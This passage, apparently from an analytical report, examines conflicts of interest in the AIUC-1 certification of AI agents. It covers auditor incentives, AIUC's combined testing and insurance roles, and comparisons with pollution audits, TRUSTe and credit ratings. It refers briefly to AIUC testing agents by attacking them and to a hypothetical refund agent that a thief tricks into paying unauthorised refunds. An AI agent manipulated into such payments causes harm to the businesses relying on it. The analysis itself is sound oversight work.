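If AIUC issued the certificate on 13 April 2026, it runs until April 2027, and Fieldguide should have results from at least two retests by mid-October 2026. The certificate can't cover the rules that AIUC added in July. Those rules are about generated code, so they probably matter little to an accounting firm unless its agents write software.

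An accounting firm that read only the press release would know that Fieldguide's agents had met the standard, but not which version of the agents or which version of the standard. This omission isn't unusual.

BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced an AIUC-1 certificate on 18 November 2026. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the company called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one. That claim doesn't identify which agents the certificate covers, and a platform can contain several. One might match invoices to payments while another posts entries to the accounts, and a mistake by the second could end up in a company's financial statements. A finance director should find out which of BlackLine's agents AIUC tested, and whether the one she wants can change the accounts without an employee's approval.

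She should also ask what BlackLine will tell her after the purchase. A contract can require a seller to report a new model, a new tool, a failed retest or a suspension within, say, five working days. With such a term, the retailer with the refund agent would have heard about the August test in time to turn off automatic refunds.

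## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

The retailer relies on the auditor's report, but the seller of the refund agent chooses the auditor and pays her firm. If the seller dislikes her findings, it can hire a different firm next year. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, which can affect how closely they examine a vendor's evidence.

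An auditor who wants to keep a client can be lenient without lying. AIUC-1 sets no sample size, so she can look at five large refunds instead of 60. She can also accept the seller's explanation of an unapproved payment without asking for the other refunds that took the same path. Each decision is easy to defend, and she can still report accurately what she did.

### What a strict auditor can lose

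As a hypothetical example, suppose an AIUC-1 client brings the audit firm a profit of $20,000 a year, and the firm expects four more audits, worth $80,000 in total, if the client stays. If a report with serious findings raises the chance that the client leaves from 10% to 40%, strictness costs the firm an average of 0.3 × $80,000 = $24,000 in lost profit.

Leniency can also cost the firm money if someone discovers it. If p is the chance of discovery and L is the resulting loss, the firm does better by being strict when p × L is more than $24,000. A large firm that would lose an AIUC-1 practice worth $2 million does better by being strict if the chance of discovery is above 1.2%, while the threshold for a small firm with a practice worth $160,000 is 15%. The partner in charge of the audit may have more reason to be lenient than her firm does, because she could lose her bonus along with the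 client.

Defenders of the arrangement argue that auditors have reputations to protect. Only a handful of firms audit against AIUC-1, and most of them sell many other services that depend on customers' trust. But a firm's reputation suffers only if people can trace a failure to its audit. If the refund agent pays a thief in August, the seller can reply that the model has changed since January. Even a well-known firm may risk its reputation. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after Enron's false accounts came to light, but by then Enron's shareholders had already lost money.

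Professional rules constrain a licensed accountant who signs an opinion more than they constrain a firm without licensed accountants. Liability matters if the retailer can sue the auditor, which usually requires the auditor to have accepted the retailer as an intended user of the report. Even then, few retailers would sue over a few hundred wrong refunds, though a hospital might sue over an injured patient.

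AIUC can also withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but only if it notices the poor audits. Its own tests of the agent won't show that the auditor overlooked missing contracts or incomplete logs.

### The experiment in Gujarat

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when such restraints have little effect in practice. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed the way auditors were hired and paid, then measured how honestly they reported.

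A court had introduced the audits in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential hired an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could take on at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could withdraw the certification of an auditor who filed false reports.

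Despite these rules, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

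| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Checks on the auditor's readings | Very few | Unannounced second measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
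| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges took the second measurements, or backchecks, of the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the staff backcheck some plants under the ordinary system to compare the two groups.

The results for particles in boiler smoke show how auditors cheated. Under the ordinary system, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% of the backchecks were above it. The auditors also reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. They seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

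Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all the pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This result is also evidence against the view that auditors who deal closely with clients will be biased whatever their incentives.

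The plants responded by polluting less. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

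### From factories to AI agents

Much like a Gujarat plant, the seller of the refund agent chooses the auditor, pays her and wants a pass, and the people who read her report rarely check it against the evidence. Gujarat also shows that limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing certification may fail when nobody checks the auditors' work.

The size of the effect in Gujarat doesn't carry over to AIUC-1. The Gujarat auditors mostly sold a document that plants needed by law but the regulator hardly used. AIUC-1's auditors include large firms with other business at stake, and buyers may read the report before paying for an agent. AIUC also tests the agent itself, but that is less of a difference, because the Gujarat regulator inspected most of the plants and took readings, and auditors still filed false reports. No comparable study of AIUC-1 audits appears to exist, so it would be wrong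 to assume they have a similar share of false passes.

Some AIUC-1 evidence would be harder to check than smoke from a boiler. A second technician can measure the particles in smoke, but two honest auditors may disagree on whether the seller's list of risks is adequate. Refund records are easier to check than smoke because a second auditor can draw a new sample from the same six months long after the first audit, whereas the smoke is gone within minutes.

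### Websites with a TRUSTe seal

A certificate can also mislead buyers because of who applies for it. The seller of a weak refund agent may want a certificate more than the seller of a good one, whose customers already recommend it. If the audit is easy, the certificate will attract sellers of weak agents, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this problem among websites with privacy seals. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own descriptions of their practices. Edelman compared TRUSTe-certified sites with others among roughly half a million popular sites. He judged whether a site was trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, which entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. SiteAdvisor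 also installed sites' downloads on test computers and scanned them for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But only about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

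Edelman considered whether complex sites were both more likely to get certified and more likely to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the certified sites were still less likely to be trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. The objection to SiteAdvisor is fair, since a site can send a lot of email without breaking its privacy policy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors who saw a "trust" seal probably expected it to mean more than an accurate privacy policy.

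TRUSTe's record on complaints also looked weak. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. In its reply, TRUSTe pointed to a company it had publicly expelled after complaints.

Payment by the applicant can't be the whole explanation, because a rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged fees, up to $7,000 a year, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data (about 1%) were untrustworthy. BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. The sample was small, so the true share of untrustworthy sites could have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, and among sites with forms or downloads Edelman found no significant benefit from the seal. BBBOnLine's process was also slow, and TRUSTe's easier one attracted more customers. BBBOnLine had issued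 only 631 certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined.

AIUC-1 requires much more of applicants than TRUSTe did, because an outside auditor examines the evidence and AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. A weak agent should therefore be harder to certify than a strong one. This deters companies with weak agents only as long as auditors don't compete for clients by making certification easier.

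TRUSTe's decline was also gradual. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 appeared untrustworthy in Edelman's data, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 did. He judged the older sites by their later behaviour, so the early figures are approximate. Still, a buyer can infer little about who will hold AIUC-1 certificates in five years from the well-known companies that received the first ones.

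### Advice from the auditor

An auditor who helps a seller prepare for certification may later have to judge her own advice, and accounts of whether AIUC-1 auditors may give such help are hard to reconcile. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing from early 2026, states that impartiality requirements bar the audit firm from providing preparatory or supporting services. Cabahu sells those preparatory services itself, so it has a commercial interest in the rule. Schellman describes itself as "an independent assessor only, not as a consultant or advisor", which fits Cabahu's account, but its February announcement listed "certification guidance" among its services.

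Sensiba promises "practical recommendations" and describes a stage in which its staff work with the client to collect evidence. The gaps are closed by the end of that stage, but Sensiba doesn't say who closes them. Its staff might only point them out and leave the client to fix them.

None of these firms quotes AIUC's rule, so it is unclear exactly what the rule allows. A buyer can at least ask the seller what else it bought from the audit firm.

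The rules for certifying AI management systems make a workable distinction between identifying problems and advising on how to fix them. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, allows auditors to point out opportunities for improvement "without recommending specific solutions". Under the checklist, certifiers also can't avoid the ban on doing a client's internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. These rules don't bind AIUC-1 auditors, but AIUC could adopt the same distinction, which might work as follows for the refund agent.

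| What the auditor does | Would she later judge her own work? |
|---|---|
| Explains that control D003.2 calls for limits on rates or transactions | No |
| Reports that the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions | No |
| Tells the engineers to put the limit in the refund tool and take prices from the order database | Yes |
| Writes the seller's plan for responding to a data breach | Yes |

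The boundary between the second and third rows is sometimes unclear. An auditor who says that instructions alone are too weak has almost told the engineers to use code. That is acceptable because she has explained what the control requires and left them to decide how to meet it. She shouldn't review their design in advance and promise that it will pass.

Accountants already face this problem in SOC 2 work. Sensiba's *AICPA Emphasizes Auditor Independence in the SOC 2 Industry* acknowledges that auditors risk reviewing their own work if they also provide readiness services. ForHumanity, a non-profit that develops audit schemes for AI, gives the two jobs separate names. Its *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* uses "pre-audit service provider" for someone who helps a client prepare. The provider works privately for the client and can't guarantee that the client will pass the audit.

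If advice and auditing had to come from separate firms, a start-up with ten employees would have to pay a consultant to explain the controls and then an auditor to check them. AIUC could reduce that cost by publishing sample answers for common controls. Every company would get the same help, and no auditor would have a stake in one seller's design.

### Fieldguide as applicant and supplier

Fieldguide sells software to audit firms and has an AIUC-1 certificate for its AI agents. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in Fieldguide's announcement that the Fieldguide platform "supports AIUC-1 audits". Fieldguide is therefore both certified under the scheme and a supplier to its auditors.

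An audit firm that used Fieldguide's platform for all its AIUC-1 work would have a conflict of interest if it had to audit Fieldguide's agents. If it found that the agents sometimes skip entries when they read a log, it would have to question every other audit for which it used them, and it might owe its clients refunds or explanations. Schellman audited Fieldguide, but the announcement doesn't indicate whether Schellman uses the platform, so there is no evidence that this conflict arose.

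Auditors could also miss failures without any conflict of interest. If several audit firms use the same AI agents to compare refunds with approval records, one error in those agents could hide the same kind of failure at many sellers.

BSI raised a related concern in 2025, noting that many of the hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance also develop AI. A ban would go too far, because audit firms need software and somebody has to audit the company that makes it. A better rule would require the auditor of Fieldguide's agents to be a firm that doesn't use them. Firms that use the platform could repeat part of each audit by hand and record where the results differed.

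### Remedies and their costs

AIUC could assign an auditor to each seller instead of letting the seller choose. The assignment couldn't be entirely random, because an auditor who understands customer-service agents may not be able to judge generated code. With only about seven firms in the scheme, two or three might be suitable for a given seller. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and auditors of most software do need that time. A seller that dislikes its assigned auditor could still leave AIUC-1, which the Gujarat plants couldn't legally do with their audit scheme.

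Pooled fees would stop a seller from rewarding a lenient auditor directly. Sellers would pay into a fund according to the complexity of their agents, and the fund would pay every auditor the same rate for the same work. Somebody would have to set that rate and revise it. Auditors would do less thorough work if the rate was too low, and some would still do the minimum and keep the difference if it was generous.

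Rotation is simpler but weaker. In Gujarat, a firm that had to leave one plant after three years still needed other plants to hire it, so leniency still helped it win work. Each new auditor also has to learn the system from the beginning. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years. American lawmakers considered compulsory rotation after Enron but decided against it.

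Having another firm repeat some audits looks like the best place to start. If it repeated the main checks in a random 20% of AIUC-1 audits, an auditor with 15 clients a year would have a 96% chance of having at least one audit repeated (1 − 0.8^15). If it repeated only 5%, the chance would be 54%. But an auditor who was lenient with just one client would have only a 20% chance of having that audit repeated, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of being caught.

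The cost would be modest. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a full audit costs $30,000 and repeating the main checks costs $10,000. Rechecking a 20% sample would then add an average of $2,000 per certificate, or about 7%. The second firm would need the same configuration exports and logs as the first, because the agent may have changed since the first audit.

Choosing that second firm is harder. A competitor might exaggerate faults to win the client, or overlook them in the hope that other auditors will do the same for it. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the backchecks weren't allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they had no clients to win or protect. AIUC could look for a university or a security company that doesn't sell AIUC-1 audits.

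Published reports would let buyers compare auditors. Publishing them in full would expose security details and discourage sellers from applying, but AIUC could publish a few figures for each audit firm, such as the number of audits, the average sample size and the number of nonconformities. If one firm found no problems in 40 audits while the others averaged three per audit, buyers would have reason to ask why. The researchers in Gujarat found a similar warning sign in the cluster of readings just below the limit.

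Edelman recommended that regulators make certifiers publish complaints about the sites they certify, and hold certifiers liable for their worst mistakes. Liability would give the retailer a remedy, but auditors would charge more to cover the risk and might refuse to examine agents that can move money.

Without waiting for any of this, the retailer can tell the seller which audit firms it trusts and ask how long the current one has had the job. A large customer that does so gives the seller a commercial reason to choose a strict auditor.

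### What the law adds

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

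The register probably doesn't cover a voluntary AIUC-1 audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an early version of the bill, describes minimum standards for AI audits "pursuant to any state statutes". No state law requires the seller of the refund agent to get an AIUC-1 certificate, so those standards would not have covered its audit. Legislators later amended the bill, so an audit firm should check the final wording before relying on that limit.

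The register could still help buyers indirectly. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version of the bill that would let members of the public report misconduct by an enrolled auditor. The agency in charge expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year on the programme, which suggests it would do more than keep a list of names. If an AIUC-1 audit firm enrolled because of other work, a retailer could look for reports about it, provided the state published them. Enrolment wouldn't mean that the state had approved the firm's AIUC-1 audits.

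SB 813 covers compliance with state law and AIUC-1 auditors check a private standard, so an AIUC-1 certificate wouldn't count as verification under SB 813 unless the organisation behind it qualified and assessed what the law requires.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A seller that buys an AIUC-1 audit to satisfy its customers isn't acting under that law. An audit firm might reuse some of its AIUC-1 evidence in a statutory audit, but it would have to judge that evidence against the duties in the statute. A legal duty to be audited creates customers who want only the report, as happened in Gujarat, so Illinois will also need to check the auditors.

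The EU AI Act has the most detailed independence rules. For some high-risk systems, a provider needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars their staff from designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It also forbids consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A notified body may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations, which is close to Fieldguide's case.

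Even under these rules, a provider can usually choose its notified body. The exceptions are certain systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses. The Act's rules on advice and ownership therefore don't usually stop a provider from looking for an easier assessor. Article 31 doesn't apply to AIUC-1 audits because they aren't assessments under the Act, and an ordinary refund agent wouldn't need a notified body anyway.

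General consumer law applies to private certification. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of failing to recheck sites in more than 1,000 cases, despite telling the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. An AIUC-1 auditor who claimed to have examined 60 refunds without looking at them could face a similar complaint. An auditor who examined only five and reported that honestly would probably be safe, even if the retailer learned little from the audit.

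## A standard owner that also tests, certifies and insures

If the seller of the refund agent finds a lenient auditor, AIUC may still catch the faults. AIUC tests the agent and has told the Financial Stability Board that it reviews the assessment materials before issuing the certificate. But AIUC also has money at stake in the result, and its interests are harder to work out than the auditor's because it has so many roles.

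### Six jobs in one company

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants close gaps, tests agents, issues certificates and arranges insurance. Its help to applicants can be substantial. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, co-founder Rajiv Dattani says AIUC had to work "in a much more hands-on way" with a customer that had two or three employees to put the required security measures in place.

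Six jobs make fifteen pairs, and each pair could give AIUC a reason to do one of the two jobs badly.

| Pair of jobs | Possible conflict |
|---|---|
| Writing and accrediting | AIUC could drop an auditor who criticises a weak requirement |
| Writing and helping | Unclear requirements increase demand for AIUC's help |
| Writing and testing | AIUC could leave out risks that its own tests can't measure |
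| Writing and certifying | AIUC could relax a rule that many paying applicants fail |
| Writing and insuring | AIUC could neglect harms that no policy covers |
| Accrediting and helping | An auditor who faults a safeguard may be faulting AIUC's advice |
| Accrediting and testing | An auditor may hesitate to question AIUC's test results |
| Accrediting and certifying | AIUC earns more if the auditors it accredits pass more applicants |
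| Accrediting and insuring | AIUC could favour auditors whose reports make agents easy to insure |
| Helping and testing | AIUC tests safeguards that it recommended |
| Helping and certifying | If AIUC refuses a certificate, it admits that its help didn't work |
| Helping and insuring | AIUC could recommend a policy where the agent needs a better safeguard |
| Testing and certifying | A bad test result can cost AIUC a customer |
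| Testing and insuring | The same results affect the price and sale of a policy that earns AIUC a commission |
| Certifying and insuring | If AIUC suspends a certificate, it may lose the commission too |

There is no public evidence that AIUC has given in to any of these temptations. The temptations in the last three rows matter most because they affect the result the retailer relies on.

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says in the same interview that the first round of testing sometimes finds failure rates of up to 25% for certain attacks, and that fixes often cut those rates by 90%. An agent that started at 25% would then still fail 2.5% of the time on those attacks. Kvist says that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement call, guided by how much assurance customers want and will pay for. Any certifier would have to make that judgement, but AIUC makes it about a customer who may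 be about to renew a contract or buy an insurance policy.

AIUC quickly compares the applicant with the standard, then agrees a price before testing starts. Kvist confirms that prices range from five to six figures, and customers commit for a year. So AIUC would probably keep the first year's fee if it refused a certificate, but it would risk losing the renewal and any insurance commission.

When AIUC launched, *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reported that its business would probably also include managed services and a marketplace. If AIUC earned money from safeguards sold through a marketplace, it would profit from any requirement that made sellers of AI agents buy them. Some of the founders Konrad asked were optimistic about AIUC, while others feared a "new racket".

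AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that banks should use outside assurance only if the assessor's conflicts of interest are transparent. In the same document, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but the disclosure doesn't mention that it also earns money from insurance.

### The comparison with credit ratings

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this chain of incentives more important than the vendor's freedom to choose the scope and the auditor. He also reports that another critic, Zack Korman, argues that the combination creates conflicts of interest at every step, but he doesn't give Korman's reasoning. The table supports Korman's conclusion, but it doesn't show whether AIUC has a stronger reason to be strict.

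Zeltser's closest precedent is the credit-rating business. A bank that sells a bond pays an agency such as Moody's to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. If one agency was strict, a bank could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

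AIUC closely resembles the rating agencies. In both cases, the seller pays and the buyer relies on the result. The agencies also gave banks feedback on how to structure a security to get the rating the banks wanted, much as AIUC helps applicants close gaps.

But no rival can issue an AIUC-1 certificate, so a seller can't shop around within the scheme. It can only threaten to use a different scheme, and that threat will grow if other certificates for AI agents catch on. Regulators had also written credit ratings into the rules on what banks and funds could hold, so investors needed the ratings even if they doubted them. The retailer doesn't have to rely on a certificate and can try out the refund agent before buying.

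AIUC compares poorly with rating agencies on regulatory oversight. Since the crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has had to examine each registered rating agency every year, but no regulator does the same for AIUC.

### AIUC's reply

In response to the comparison with Moody's, Kvist says the rating agency had no direct financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation. Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle government claims over its ratings, but this was roughly a decade after issuing them. AIUC's founders say their own income would fall as soon as certified agents produced large insurance losses. Dattani says AIUC would earn much less or nothing, and Kvist adds that the insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

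If that is right, AIUC has a reason to be strict that an independent certifier lacks. It also has a reason to avoid useless requirements, since they would put insurance buyers off. AIUC would also learn from claims which safeguards fail in practice. A certifier with no link to insurance might never hear that a thief had tricked the refund agent, because the seller would have little reason to report it.

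Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes jobs at start-ups, calls this arrangement AIUC's main advantage over companies that only audit or only insure. The argument is serious, but it depends on how much of a loss AIUC itself would bear.

### Who pays the claims

AIUC doesn't pay insurance claims itself. Insurance Journal (2025) described it at launch as offering liability cover, which could suggest that it does. Dattani explains in the interview that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers carry the risk, so AIUC doesn't need to hold capital for claims.

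In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve describes AIUC as a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. A coverholder may accept risks for insurers within agreed limits. Proeve says Beazley is the insurer behind AIUC's policies, but AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) refers only to "leading insurers" without naming them.

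AIUC gets a commission from the insurer, according to both its founders and the newsletter, but their accounts of it differ. Dattani says AIUC's pay depends on the profit from the policies. According to the newsletter, AIUC gets a commission on the premiums, which is usually most of such an insurance agent's income, and may get a further payment if losses are low enough and sales high enough. If the newsletter is right, AIUC would keep most of its income in a year with heavy claims. It would also have a reason to sell more policies, which it can do only by certifying more AI agents.

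Sellers don't have to buy the insurance. AIUC announced the ElevenLabs policy in February 2026 as the first of its kind, but Ada's certificate appears to date from July 2025, so AIUC was probably certifying agents for months before it insured any. Dattani expects that some lower-risk products won't need insurance. If the seller of the refund agent buys only the certificate, AIUC earns a fee and has no stake in any claim.

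### When leniency would pay

Suppose AIUC must decide whether to pass a weak version of the refund agent. All figures here are invented. If AIUC passes the agent, it earns a $50,000 fee and a $40,000 insurance commission, or $90,000 in total. The pass also adds 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $5 million claim, which is an expected loss of $150,000. AIUC therefore loses money by passing the agent only if it bears more than 60% of the claim (90,000/150,000).

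The threshold varies a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | AIUC's gain from a pass | Expected extra claims | Share AIUC must bear before leniency costs it money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $90,000 | $150,000 | 60% |
| AIUC would keep the fee even if it refused | $40,000 | $150,000 | 27% |
| The weakness adds only 1 point | $90,000 | $50,000 | More than the whole claim |
| The weakness adds 10 points | $90,000 | $500,000 | 18% |
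| The claim would be $50 million | $90,000 | $1.5 million | 6% |
| The seller buys no insurance | $50,000 | None | Leniency always pays |

AIUC's argument therefore works best for weaknesses that could cause very large insured losses, and badly for minor ones, such as an agent occasionally paying a refund it shouldn't.

AIUC probably bears only a small share of a loss. If a claim costs it the $40,000 commission on that one policy, it bears 0.8% of a $5 million loss. The insurer could instead tie AIUC's commission to the combined results of all its policies. With 20 such policies, AIUC would have $800,000 at risk, or 16% of the claim, and it would need 75 policies to reach 60%. But if the commission is a fifth of the premium, 75 policies bring the insurer $15 million a year in premiums. The insurer could pay one $5 million claim and perhaps still make a profit, in which case AIUC would keep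 much of its commission.

A commission based on profit gives AIUC little reason to refuse one valuable customer. It does more to discourage AIUC from lowering the standard for everyone, because claims from many weak agents could wipe out the profit.

#### Losing the insurer

AIUC would lose much more if the insurer ended the arrangement or customers stopped trusting the certificate. Suppose its future business is worth $20 million. If every claim of this kind destroyed that business, a 3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a claim would cost AIUC an expected $600,000, compared with the $90,000 it gains from leniency. Leniency would lose AIUC money overall if such a claim had more than a 15% chance of ending the business (90,000/600,000).

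This low threshold makes AIUC's reply more convincing than the commission alone does. The threshold rises a little if AIUC passes many weak agents, because it can go out of business only once. With 20 weak agents, AIUC would gain $1.8 million and the chance of at least one extra claim would be about 46% (1 − 0.97^20), so the threshold would be about 20%.

The insurer could also protect itself without leaving, by raising the premium, lowering the limit or excluding refunds from the policy. It would stop losing money, but the agent would be as weak as before and its certificate would still be valid.

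If the agent isn't insured, its failure won't lead to an insurance claim. AIUC would then suffer only if the failure became public and people blamed the certificate rather than a later change to the agent.

This also assumes that the insurer can tell a strict test from a lenient one. Dattani says insurers can feed the failure rates from AIUC's tests directly into their pricing models. Proeve has seen no public evidence that such results predict the number or size of claims. He quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that current methods of evaluating AI "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". If Gallagher Re is right, an insurer might need several years of claims to learn that AIUC had become lenient.

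Proeve also objects that test data can't be independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. Strictly, AIUC is the insurer's agent, but it earns money from the policy, so the objection still applies. He wants an independent organisation between the insurer and its customers, similar to a credit-rating agency. But independence from the insurer isn't enough, since rating agencies have given inflated ratings to bonds they had no stake in.

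### What the policies cover

Why You Should Join reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million in losses from false answers, data leaks, intellectual property infringement, brand damage and wrong actions such as incorrect refunds. A small seller may buy far less coverage.

Neither the newsletter nor AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs gives claims data, the exclusions, the premium or the retention, which is the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays. Proeve describes AI liability claims in general as sparse and the total premium for dedicated policies as immaterial. So there is no public record yet of the mechanism that AIUC's founders describe, in which losses reduce their income and force them to be stricter.

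In the newsletter's example, an agent pays out several thousand dollars in unauthorised refunds and the insurer covers the loss above the retention. With a $25,000 retention, the insurer would pay nothing. A thief could collect 100 refunds of $180 from the refund agent, $18,000 in total, without causing a claim, and neither the insurer nor AIUC would lose any money.

AIUC's reply might fail altogether for uses that its insurers exclude. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, which also tests AI systems before insuring them, avoids medical diagnostics and mental health. If AIUC's insurers did the same, AIUC could certify a medical agent without risking insurance losses, even though a mistake by that agent could kill a patient.

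The retailer should also find out whom the policy protects. If it covers only the seller's liability, the retailer may first have to show that the seller was at fault. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, AIUC predicted in a July 2026 report disputes in which a business blames the developer and the developer replies that the customer misconfigured the agent. A retailer that had raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 would be in a weak position.

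That report is also an argument for buying what AIUC sells. It estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that don't mention AI. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among its co-authors, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance.

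### Contributors with certificates

Some companies help AIUC write the standard and also need to meet it. Kvist lists Ada, Intercom, Cognition and the image-generation company Recraft among the founding technical contributors. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry later included an AIUC-1 entry for Ada. Lovable similarly helped write the rules for coding agents and needed to meet them. ElevenLabs holds a certificate and an insurance policy, but Kvist doesn't name it as a contributor.

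Dattani says that companies going through certification tell AIUC which safeguards work well for them. AIUC uses this information, which it would find hard to get elsewhere, in its quarterly revisions. But a company can suggest safeguards it already has. If Ada proposed a filter it had built two years earlier, a smaller competitor might have to spend months building one to get the same certificate.

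Anthropic's deputy head of security helps shape AIUC-1, an Anthropic co-founder has invested in AIUC, and Anthropic's models can run inside certified agents. As a model developer, Anthropic also benefits from the rule on catastrophic misuse, which accepts developers' own test results and sets no minimum for them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for that rule.

AIUC could deal with much of this by publishing who proposed each change to the standard and who stood to be certified under it. Buyers could then judge whether a new control looked like one company's product description.

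### Ways to split the roles

A separate certification body could decide whether to certify an agent, instead of AIUC. AIUC would still write the standard and run the tests, but it couldn't approve an agent to win a renewal or a commission. But if several bodies competed for applicants, companies selling agents could look for the most lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies. A single body would prevent this, provided AIUC didn't receive a royalty for each certificate.

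Outside accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 would change less. AIUC would still certify agents, but it would have to limit its advice to applicants, identify its insurance income as a risk to its impartiality, and show how it controlled that risk. An assessor could look closely at the agents that had barely passed but couldn't make AIUC write a stricter standard, because accreditation covers how a certifier applies the requirements, not whether they are demanding enough.

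Independent testers would remove the conflict of interest between testing and insuring. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise needed to evaluate the most powerful AI systems. Some of them could also test a refund agent by attacking it. The seller shouldn't choose the tester, because the tester would then have the same reason to be lenient as the auditor. It would be better for the insurer to choose, because it pays for losses caused by flaws the tester misses. For agents without insurance, AIUC could assign testers at random from a list.

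AIUC could also hand the standard to a non-profit. AIUC could then no longer relax a rule that its customers kept failing. But if the non-profit got most of its money from certified companies, they could pressure it instead. It might also be slower than AIUC to add rules for new products.

Outside accreditation and independent testers together look like the best first step. They would cover the decisions that affect the retailer most directly, and AIUC could keep revising the standard every quarter. Accreditation would take time, but AIUC could now hire outside testers for a sample of agents and publish how often their results differed from its own.

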